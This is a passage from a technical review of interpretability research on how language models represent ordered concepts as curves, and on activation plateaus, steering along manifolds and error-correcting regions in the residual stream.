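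Block-sparse dictionaries build the groups into training instead. They divide the entries into blocks and penalise the length of each block's coefficient vector, $\lambda\sum_g \lVert z_g\rVert_2$, which pushes whole blocks to zero but not single entries within an active block. If coefficients can be negative, one block of two entries can represent a circle. For a circle of radius 1, the block penalty is the same at every point, whereas the ordinary penalty on two perpendicular axes, $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, varies between 1 and 1.41. Rotating the axes within a block changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the block's plane can be stable even though its axes are arbitrary. The unstable entries of ordinary SAEs show the same pattern. In June 2026, Fel and other researchers reported that such dictionaries capture manifolds of visual concepts in image models. However, the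 designer has to choose the block size, and a block could group unrelated entries.

### Blended atoms or tiled manifolds

The two explanations imply opposite effects of increasing dictionary size and the number of active entries. If unstable entries are blends of atoms, a larger dictionary with enough active entries should separate the atoms, and the results should converge. If the entries are tiles, a larger dictionary should cut the same manifold into smaller pieces, and allowing more active entries should dilute it further.

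Some evidence that seems to favour tiling fits both accounts. Peng and colleagues recovered the curved arrangement of the year's 366 dates, written as month and day, by plotting only the activity of twelve month entries from their largest Gemini dictionary. Eight colour entries were enough to do the same for colours. A curve in a plot can therefore come from entries whose activity rises and falls together. Bhalla and colleagues found that entries from different SAEs aligned weakly in general but strongly when compared by their activity on a single manifold. This shows that the dictionaries capture the same overall shape, but not whether they have the same entries at the same points along the manifold.

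Persistence at a similarity of 0.7 also does not rule out tiling. If one dictionary tiles a circle with 8 evenly spaced entries and another with 16, every entry in the smaller dictionary lies within 11.25 degrees of one in the larger, a similarity of at least 0.98. All eight would count as persistent, even if none were an atom. Two dictionaries with 8 evenly spaced entries each would match at 0.92 or better, however the seeds rotated them around the circle. An evenly tiled circle therefore cannot easily explain why dictionaries trained with different seeds fail to match. For tiling to explain this, it would have to involve manifolds with more dimensions, fewer and wider tiles, or entries that mix in something else.

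A stricter count by Peng and colleagues is more informative because it would exclude the tiles of the circle, which all have close neighbours. It accepts a match only if neither entry has another possible partner above 0.7. In the test with different training texts, this rule lowered the share of matching entries only from 26–59 per cent to 25–57 per cent. Few of the stable entries in the embedding models can therefore belong to a closely packed tiling, though the count does not show what the unstable entries are.

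Training dictionaries of increasing size on the same residual stream, with several seeds at each size, would separate the two explanations if we compared their entries for one finely graded variable, such as temperature or hue. Days of the week would not work, because both explanations allow for seven stable entries. If there are atoms, the number of entries for the variable should level off as the dictionaries grow, and each entry should respond most strongly to the same value whatever the seed. If the entries tile a manifold, their number should keep rising, and the values they respond to most strongly should shift from seed to seed. Frequent words such as "red" could cause tiles to form at the same hues in every dictionary, so temperatures or other numbers that appear about equally often in text would make a fairer test.

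As the dictionary grows, the overlap between neighbouring entries should also rise if they tile a continuous shape and fall if they are blends of separate features. On a circle tiled by $N$ entries, the overlap is $\cos(2\pi/N)$, which rises from 0.71 for 8 entries to 0.92 for 16 and 0.98 for 32. Peng and colleagues found that the median similarity among 22 entries for words beginning with A fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 entries to 0.008 in one of 131,072. But first letters are discrete, and the same measurement on temperature or hue in a generative model's middle layers could show a rise.

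## Curved representations in language models and their use in computation

Language models' activations for weekdays, months, years, ages and other ordered concepts lie on curves. But a model can contain such a curve without using it. GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle in calendar order, but when Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave the model prompts like "Two days from Monday is", it got only 8 of 49 right, while guessing among the seven days would get about 7. To show that a model computes with a curve, researchers have to move an activation along it and check that the output changes as predicted.

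An earlier version of the paper prompted Olah's defence of the additive model. The published version explicitly accepts that features combine by addition and disputes only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

### When a feature needs two dimensions

Anyone can plot two unrelated one-dimensional features against each other, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that are two-dimensional in their own right. They define a feature as a function that turns some of a model's inputs into a list of numbers. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits the list into parts $a$ and $b$ whose probability distribution has one of these forms:

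$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(a,b)=w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p_2(a,b).$$

In the first form, which they call separable, knowing $a$ reveals nothing about $b$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places. In the second, a mixture, $b$ is exactly zero on a share $w$ of the inputs. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A circle has neither form, however it is rotated. It is not separable because knowing the horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to at most two values, and it is not a mixture because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

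Real activations are noisy, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores:

$$S(f)=\min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\,P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Big).$$

The separability index $S$ is the least information, in bits, that one part of the feature gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index $M$ is the largest share of points that fit in one thin band, whose width depends on $\epsilon$ (0.1 in the tests). A two-dimensional feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M$.

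GPT-2's weekday feature scored 0.95 bits on the separability index and 0.475 on the mixture index, better than most candidates. The second score means that a narrow band around a line can contain 47.5 per cent of the feature's points, compared with about 22 per cent for an evenly filled circle. Seven exact points on a circle would be a mixture by the strict definition, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the distribution. Whether the weekday feature is strictly irreducible therefore depends on whether the model uses the space between the days.

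### Finding the circles and changing them

Engels and colleagues looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, which they expected to tile a circle with many entries. Neighbouring entries would then have similar directions, so they grouped entries by similarity of direction, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the results. (Bhalla and colleagues later found similarity of direction a poor guide to which entries belong together, so this method may miss some curves.)

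Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the group for days ranked 9th, the group for years of the twentieth century 15th and the group for months 28th. Combining the scores differently moved months down to 105th. The search also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first measured intensity. The whole shape was therefore closer to a cone, which matches Olah's picture of rays from zero.

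The researchers then tested whether larger models use the circles. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. For each layer, the researchers fitted a linear map from the five leading components of the activation at the day or month token to a point on an ideal circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's ideal point in the circle's plane and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. The averaging removed any other information about the day that the model might have used.

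They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, changing the circle altered the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Changing the circle usually worked better than replacing only the five leading components. The effect faded after about layer 15, by which point the models were copying the day or month to the last token of the prompt.

The plane that the autoencoder search had found in Mistral also worked, although nobody had fitted it to these questions. At layer 8, the new answer outscored the old one by 2.01 on average, a lead that makes it about seven times as likely as the old one. The fitted plane gave a lead of 2.58. At layer 6, the fitted plane had no effect, but the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32.

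These results show that later layers read the day from the circle's plane, but not that the models add days by rotating an angle. Engels and colleagues also set Mistral's activation to points throughout the disc, out to twice the usual radius, and concluded from the top-scoring answers that the angle encodes the day. But the answer is always one of seven days, so the disc would divide into sectors even if the model picked the nearest of seven directions and looked up the answer. Mistral also answered only 31 of 49 questions correctly, fewer than an accurate rotation would have.

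### Early Monday and late Monday

Engels and colleagues noted that the weekday activations sit in seven clusters with nothing between them. To test whether activations could fall between the clusters, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of 32, the "very early" phrase for each day lay closer to the previous day and the "very late" phrase closer to the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. One would expect this if the circle represents continuous time, but the researchers did not change the activations to test whether the model uses them as times.

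Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the time of day moves activations around the circle of weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times. The time shifted the activation in the expected direction, but never by more than 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if the circle were continuous, midnight should be at least 22 degrees from each. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represented the time of day almost entirely outside the circle's plane, which contained only 0.2 per cent of the variation between hours.

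They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation at "Wednesday" along the circle towards the next or previous day. This hardly changed the predicted hour. Moving the activation the same distance in the direction that separates late from early, which lies outside the circle's plane, changed the prediction by one or two hours. The shifts that Engels and colleagues saw are therefore real but probably a side effect of the wording. Llama, at least, represents the hour along a direction outside the plane of the circle that represents the day.

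### What word statistics leave unexplained

Co-occurrence statistics explain the shape of these circles well. The theory of Karkada and colleagues also predicts an open, rippled curve for sequences with two ends, such as the years of history, and the researchers found matching curves in word embeddings and large language models. The shape comes from the text alone, which helps explain why GPT-2 has circles that it cannot use.

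The theory does not predict the patching results. Word statistics can place Thursday between Wednesday and Friday, but whether a later layer reads that position depends on the weights it learns in training. The two findings are compatible, since a model could get a circle from word statistics and learn to read the day from the plane of that circle, where the days differ most. How the model then uses the day is a separate question. Neither Llama nor Mistral could answer plain prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so their ability to do modular addition seems tied to the calendar. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and others in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle for the computation.

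### Counting characters to the end of a line

The number of characters so far in a line is a better test, because the count is not a word with its own embedding, so a model has to compute it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes and uses this count in text with a fixed line width, where it must predict whether the next word fits or a new line begins. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the last one breaks off after 42, at "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding " aluminum." would bring the line to 52 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

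The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. A linear readout could still predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear fit alone did not show that the model stored the count along a straight line. The ten dictionary features for ranges of the count covered the curve. Two or three were active at a time, and combining them closely reconstructed all 150 averages, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

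Removing the curve's subspace from an early layer harmed the prediction of new lines much more than other predictions. The researchers also changed the represented count in the example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another. This edit, made within the six dimensions at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model started a new line. The model therefore uses this subspace to predict line breaks.

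#### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the tokens that mark new lines. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the two curves. A head multiplies the current activation by one matrix to form a query and each earlier activation by another to form a key, and it attends most where their dot product is largest. In the residual stream, the point for a given count is not aligned with the point for a slightly larger width, but a boundary head's matrices twist one curve relative to the other to align them. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full. The same twist works for any line width because it shifts the whole curve.

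A single head is not enough to tell how many characters are left, since its output is nearly the same for 5 as for 17. Other heads use different offsets. One is most sensitive between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20, another between 10 and 20, and a third between 5 and 15. Their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, and changing the model's position on this curve changed its prediction.

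Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. When this boundary was used to score tokens in real text, a token followed by a line break scored higher than a token without one in 91 per cent of comparisons.

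The model also builds the count by combining the outputs of several heads. Five heads in the first layer estimate it from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies nearly on a straight line, and adding the outputs produces the curve. The outputs of these five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and those of eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

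The analysis also led the researchers to predict when the model would make errors. They noticed that some of these heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium example drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and the disruption correlated with how much attention they drew away from the line break.

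#### Why the curve ripples

A count has only one dimension, but its curve needs six. If the model put 150 counts along one ray, either the highest would need an enormous activation or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that makes each count similar to its neighbours and dissimilar to the rest, in as few dimensions as possible.

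This is easiest to see for $n$ points on a loop. If similarity depends only on the distance between two points, one can write it as a sum of waves:

$$\langle v_i,v_j\rangle=\sum_k \lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(i-j)}{n}.$$

Each wave takes up two dimensions, so a small space can hold only a few, and it is best to keep those with the largest $\lambda_k$. A few waves cannot make a sharp peak without extra bumps around it, so similarity falls below zero at some distance and then rises again, which the researchers call ringing. The same waves also make the curve ripple.

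This shape also makes the boundary heads' task easier. A matrix can move every point one step along the loop by rotating the plane of each wave $k$ by $2\pi k/n$. The real curve has two ends and is less precise at high counts, but waves of this kind still capture at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the best possible set of the same number of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues derived similar waves from word statistics, so ripples alone are not enough to determine whether a model inherited a curve from its text or developed it because it helps distinguish many values.

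#### Two descriptions and their cost

Gurnee and colleagues think both descriptions of the count, as ten features and as a curve, may be true, but that the feature description breaks the computation into many more pieces. They call this extra burden a "complexity tax". In terms of features, a boundary head has a table of interactions, such as one between "current count 35 to 50" and "previous line 40 to 60 characters long", while in terms of the curve it performs one twist. However, finding the curve took the researchers a lot of time and required knowing which variable to look for. Their first attempts, with probes and patching alone, made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, and they learned where to look from the dictionary features.

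Gurnee and colleagues suspect that dictionaries of different sizes divide the curve at similar places because the start of each line gives the curve a fixed point. But the model does not sharply distinguish neighbouring character counts. Probes trained to predict the exact count were typically off by 5 characters, so a point between 42 and 43 would hardly be an unusual input to the later layers. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is much further from any point in the weekday clusters.

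### Steering along curves and straight lines

In the small model of a simulated car, steering along a curve worked better than steering in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four months after January?" They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities.

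The table gives three comparisons. The first is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The second is how far outputs strayed from that curve during steering, where lower is better. For the third, the researchers searched for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve, then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve ($R^2$), with a straight line for comparison.

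| Concept | Correlation with output distances (along curve / straight line) | Departure from natural outputs (along curve / straight line) | Fit to the activation curve (path found from outputs / straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

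Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Steering along a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that some of it went to words that are not days. *Curveball Steering* (2026), which uses a polynomial version of principal component analysis to find curved paths, also reports better results than with linear methods.

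The comparison favours the curve because it is built to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it would take even a model with seven separate states through the days in order. The averages also come from prompts that strongly call for a weekday, at a layer where most of the computation is over. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, with sentences that do not ask for a day, the model's behaviour changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore have good evidence that steering works better along curves, but weaker evidence that the model computes with every point on them.

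In a further experiment, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the cells of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring cells. The activations for the words came to form a curved sheet, and steering along one axis of the sheet changed the model's position in the grid in that direction but barely in the other. Because the words were assigned arbitrarily, the sheet cannot come from word statistics in the training data, though it could still come from which words are next to each other in the prompt.

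### Beliefs inferred from a list of numbers

The mean of a set of numbers is continuous, so it avoids the problem of gaps between weekdays. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced out a smooth curve, and varying the standard deviation produced another smooth curve.

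Linear probes, each trained to identify one mean, were 87 to 99 per cent accurate, depending on the layer. The probes changed gradually with the mean, and interpolating between neighbouring probes gave an estimate of the probe for 350. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. A single direction can therefore distinguish means well within a small part of the range, but not across all of it.

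The researchers also steered the model from a mean of 300 towards one of 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. When they followed the curve, the predictions stayed close to a bell curve of the right width. When they followed a straight line, the predictions reached a mean of 500 but became far too wide. They steered the last layer, after which the model only has to turn the activation into scores for the next token. If those scores were exact log-probabilities, averaging the scores for two equally wide bell curves would give a bell curve of the same width halfway between them, so the straight line would also work. It presumably fails because the model's scores for numbers far from the mean are not exact. The experiment shows that the output depends on a curved set of activations, but it does not show that earlier layers calculate by moving along it.

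Sarfati and colleagues also found that adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation does not reproduce the activations when both vary. This is evidence against treating the mean and standard deviation as separate features in the additive model, although a single two-dimensional feature would still be consistent with that model. Their experiments covered only numerical data.

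### Comparing candidate shapes

Researchers who expect a circle can often find a projection that looks like one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead made several shapes compete. Each shape specifies an ideal distance $d(y_i,y_j)$ between two labels, such as two dates. The method looks for a linear projection $W$ of the activations $x$ that reproduces those distances, by minimising

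$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2 .$$

The researchers tried seven shapes, including straight and logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles and clusters. For a circle, the distance between two dates is $d=2\sin(\pi\min(\delta,1-\delta))$, where $\delta$ is the gap between them as a fraction of the year. For clusters, $d$ is 0 for equal labels and 1 otherwise. They then measured how well each projection reproduced these distances in data not used to fit it.

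The best-fitting shape depended on the question as well as the concept. When Llama 3.2 3B was given three people's birthdays and asked who was oldest, its representations of the dates formed a circle at the end of the prompt. When asked for "the only one born in summer", it started from the same dates but ended with separate clusters. The same model can therefore represent one variable continuously at one token and discretely at another. A logarithmic line fitted lengths of time best, but the researchers had chosen lengths with roughly logarithmic spacing, which may explain the result.

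How well a shape fits a model's representations is weak evidence that the model uses it. Of the instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 3B had the best-fitting circle of dates but chose the right person only 36 per cent of the time, when chance was 33. Llama 3.1 70B's circle fit slightly worse, but the model was right 93 per cent of the time. Among models that did better than chance, fit correlated with accuracy at about 0.5. The researchers also added noise to the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Noise in two dimensions of the date subspace reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows where the model represents the date but not whether the representation is continuous, because noise in the same plane would disrupt a set of discrete atoms just as much.

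Different shapes often had such close scores that choosing the best one took 500 rounds of resampling. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several shapes at once. Their method can only compare shapes that someone has thought of.

#### Ordered quantities in three models

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether the line-breaking results extend to other ordered quantities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. The average representations for table columns and for the depth of nested brackets lay mostly along one dimension. Those for code indentation took up two or three dimensions, and those for table rows took up between one and four. The averages for the size of numbers in text took up four or five dimensions and showed no clear order, although a linear probe could partly predict the size.

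The bracket result is weaker than the label "one-dimensional manifold" suggests. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical, and only depth 0 stood apart. A single yes-or-no feature for being outside all brackets would produce much the same pattern. Probes for bracket depth also scored 99 per cent or more on their training data but only 53 to 57 per cent on new data.

Bassi and Tomar looked for attention heads that twist these curves as the boundary heads do. For indentation, heads in Qwen rearranged the distances between values far more than heads in either Gemma model and kept the values in order. For number size, Qwen's heads also rearranged the distances strongly, but they scrambled the order of the values. A strong twist alone therefore doesn't show that a head computes with a curve.

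The researchers then replaced a token's components along the three main directions of each subspace with those of a token that had a different value. Probe accuracy fell by 49 to 67 percentage points for indentation and by 65 to 83 for table columns. Replacing the components along three random directions made almost no difference. But the researchers had chosen the directions that best separate the values, so a probe was bound to depend on them. As they acknowledge, the test shows where the information is but not whether the model's own output depends on it.

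### How researchers chose the concepts

Goodfire calls the evidence for curved geometry in neural networks "abundant and undeniable". Its examples from language models include numbers, weekdays, months, years and the count of characters in a line. All of these have an order that people already knew. Most experiments on curves need such concepts, because researchers must label each activation with a value before they can average activations or fit a curve. Two studies of spheres also started from a shape known in advance. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) found that models represent the positions of stars on a sphere, and Tiblias and colleagues found that a sphere fits models' representations of city locations better than a flat map does.

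These results make it likely that a model will represent a concept as a curve if the concept has a natural order and appears often in text. They provide much less evidence about the many dictionary features with no obvious order, such as "sarcasm" or "legal language". The choice of examples also affects the evidence that models use these curves in computation. The line-breaking study deliberately examined a task that Claude 3.5 Haiku does well, on the grounds that such tasks probably have cleaner mechanisms.

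To estimate how common curves are, researchers have to start from the activations instead of a list of concepts. Engels and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and highlighted only three circles among their 1,000 groups. They could not say whether multidimensional features are rare or they had failed to recognise others, some of which might need more than two dimensions. The months' fall from 28th to 105th shows how easily such a search could miss a multidimensional feature. Researchers who start from hand-picked concepts miss some curves too. Goodfire found its curve of rhyming words through an unsupervised search, and few people would have thought to look for it.

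## What happens between two activations

The weekday example suggested giving the later layers a point that no ordinary day produces, and the same test works for any two inputs. A researcher runs a model on two texts and records an activation from each at the same layer. The researcher then moves from one activation to the other in small steps, runs the remaining layers from each intermediate point, and measures how far the output has changed. If $A$ and $B$ are the two activations and $F$ is the rest of the model, the relative change is

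$$r(\alpha)=\frac{\lVert F(A+\alpha(B-A))-F(A)\rVert}{\lVert F(B)-F(A)\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ goes from 0 at $A$ to 1 at $B$. If the model distinguishes only a few values of a feature, $r$ should stay near 0, jump, and then stay near 1. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. If the model uses every value along the way, $r$ should rise steadily. The simplest linear hypothesis, in which later layers respond in proportion to a feature's strength, also predicts a steady rise. A plateau therefore counts against that version of the hypothesis as well as against a continuous curve.

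### Plateaus and stable regions

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested a theory that a network computing with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them before it builds up. If so, activations should sit on plateaus, where small changes have almost no effect. They took the last token's activation in ten-token texts, early in GPT-2 small, and rotated it in random directions while keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change at once. Heimersheim cautioned that this might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly when given unusual activations.

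In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Using 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, they gradually changed the last token's activation after the first layer from its value in one passage to its value in the other. In untrained models, the output changed almost steadily. In trained models, it stayed nearly constant, jumped, then stayed nearly constant again, and the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. The researchers also mapped planes through three activations in OLMo 7B, colouring each point by which of the three outputs it produced. The colours blended smoothly before training but afterwards formed solid blocks with sharp borders, which the researchers call stable regions.

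They suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. In Qwen2 0.5B, moving from the activation for "The house at the end of the street was very" to the one for "The house at the end of the street was in" produced a sharp jump. Moving from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" produced a nearly straight line, which they took to mean that both activations were in one region. But $r$ always ends at 1, so a straight line does not show whether the total change was small, as it should be within a region. A continuous account also predicts a straight line.

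The jumps may have as much to do with tokens as with meanings. In a larger sample, the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens, while those with the steadiest changes ended in the same token, even when the passages had little else in common, as with "And when the" and "how much I am in the". After only one layer, an activation probably still reflects mainly its own token. Jumps also appeared when the researchers altered layer 7 of Qwen2 1.5B, but these were less sharp.

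### How later layers make plateaus

In October 2025, experiments on the 36-layer GPT-2 Large traced where plateaus come from. The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer after the altered one flattening them a little more and sharpening the border between them. They remained when the researchers fixed the output of every attention module at its average over the whole path, but disappeared when the same was done to the MLPs. Removing the model's normalisation steps made little difference. The MLPs were most sensitive to small changes at the border between plateaus. Some pairs of texts had no plateaus.

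Converting token scores into probabilities cannot be the whole explanation for these plateaus. The conversion can produce plateaus by itself. If the difference between two tokens' scores rises steadily from −10 to 10, the second token's probability goes from 12 to 88 per cent within the middle fifth of the path. But the plateaus in GPT-2 Large were visible in the activations of earlier layers, and Janiak and colleagues measured the output before the model converted it into scores.

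However, the results strengthen a different objection, that the layers after the altered one create the plateaus. Suppose that a model stores a number $s$ between −1 and 1, and each later layer changes it to

$$s' = s + \tfrac12(s-s^3).$$

Six such layers turn starting values of 0.2 and 0.6 into 0.995 and 1.000, and −0.2 and 0.2 into −0.995 and 0.995. Both pairs began 0.4 apart, but the first is now about 0.005 apart and the second 1.99. This invented model has two plateaus even though its first layer stores a continuous number. A plateau is therefore evidence that later layers use an activation discretely, but not that the activation is stored that way.

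### Paths that leave the usual region

A straight path may also pass through points unlike anything the model normally produces. For example, the midpoint of two activations of equal length is shorter than either. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by moving the input around a circle that keeps its length constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the output of several layers changed slowly when the input was near a natural activation and quickly in between.

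They then repeated the test with two kinds of artificial activation: random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, and natural activations with their entries shuffled among inputs. Artificial pairs generally had no fast-moving barrier between them, and barrier height alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones 94 to nearly 100 per cent of the time. So roughly matching the statistics of natural activations is not enough to produce the barriers. But most of the natural pairs came from unrelated texts. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts, to behave in a more complicated way, and suggest that they may lie on a manifold.

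They also found separate regions for English, Chinese and Greek text in Llama. To switch the model from English to Chinese, they chose a steering strength for each token that would place its activation at the slowest point of the neighbouring region. On text from outside Wikipedia, the model's top choice was a Chinese token 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for the best fixed strength. The regions therefore help predict how the model will respond, though the improvement is modest. Because languages are distinct categories, this experiment does not show what happens to a graded quantity.

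### Whether feature directions have their own thresholds

A plateau could come from a general resistance to change, or each feature could have its own threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by pushing activations in two directions at once. Their main candidates for feature directions came from contrasting sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the sizes of the two pushes, each measured so that a push of size 1 in that direction alone is just enough to leave the plateau. They found that the edge of the plateau closely fitted

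$$|x_1|^p+|x_2|^p=1 .$$

If $p=2$, the edge is a circle, and a mixture of the two directions is as effective as either alone. If each direction had a completely independent threshold, the edge would be a square. An equal mixture reaches the edge at a total size of $2^{1/2-1/p}$, which is 1 for $p=2$ and approaches 1.41 as the edge approaches a square.

The median $p$ for the contrast directions was 2.3, and the result held across six models. Directions from a sparse autoencoder also gave a value above 2, while random directions and principal components gave about 2. This is evidence that models treat some directions specially, as an account based on atoms predicts. But the effect is small. At $p=2.3$, an equal mixture has to go only about 5 per cent further than a single direction. The contrast directions may be imperfect copies of the model's real features, which would make the effect look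 smaller. In a small network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

A high $p$ is not enough to identify a feature, because the researchers searched for the directions with the highest $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also point out that the plateaus could come from layers returning activations to a continuous manifold. This version of Stefan Heimersheim's idea is more careful than the first. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-2 was more sensitive to a push towards another real activation than to a random push, but Heimersheim later suspected that the choice of random baseline explained much of the difference.

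### Smooth changes between tokens

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar experiments. They replaced a word in a prompt with a blend of the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas". When they asked Llama 3 8B whether the blend was red, its answer moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the share of "bananas" increased. When they asked for the blend's most common colour, the top answer was "red" at the "apples" end, "green" in the middle and "yellow" at the "bananas" end.

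The researchers conclude that the model has knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas. A simpler explanation is that both fruits can be green. If the blend weakly activates separate features for apples and bananas, "green" could become the top prediction because both features support it. The smooth change also conflicts less with stable regions than it seems to. Apples and bananas are similar words with the same grammatical role, and Janiak and colleagues also found nearly steady changes between similar texts. Every operation in these models is continuous, so the output can never jump, and the relevant measure is how much of the change happens within a small part of the path.

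In another experiment, Marro and colleagues changed the duration of tokens, which is normally 1. Attention weights each token by its duration as well as its relevance. They gave Llama 3 8B a sentence containing "apple" four times, asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned, and gradually shortened those four tokens. The model's most likely answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 such counting tasks, models gave on average 190 per cent more distinct answers than they would have if only the number of tokens mattered. Shortening whole sentences about Alice's shopping similarly changed how many items models said she had bought.

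This is good evidence that the models do not count tokens as indivisible units. It is weaker evidence about the residual stream, because the experiment changes how attention combines tokens, not the vector stored for each token. Ignoring position, four copies of "apple" with a duration of a quarter each together contribute exactly as much to an attention average as one ordinary copy. A model that estimates the count from the total weight on "apple" would therefore answer "one", whether it stored the estimate as a continuous number or as one of several discrete features.

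### Trajectories that return after a displacement

Plateaus imply that later layers undo small changes. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed this process layer by layer, using an approach borrowed from neuroscience. They treated the residual stream as a moving point and each attention module or MLP as a step in time. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found the plane in which activations vary most, moved one prompt's activation to points on a grid in that plane, and tracked it from each point through the next 12 steps.

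Fernando and Guitchounts give different accounts of where the activation recovers in the two versions of their paper. The shorter conference version reports a pull towards the original position at layers 0 and 7, but not at later layers. The longer version reports the most robust recovery at layers 7, 15 and 23, and highly variable results at layer 0. In addition, each displacement kept only the two dimensions of the plane and set the other 4,094 to their averages, which removed nearly everything specific to the prompt. The later layers still had access to the unaltered earlier tokens, so some of the apparent recovery may have come from attention restoring the deleted information.

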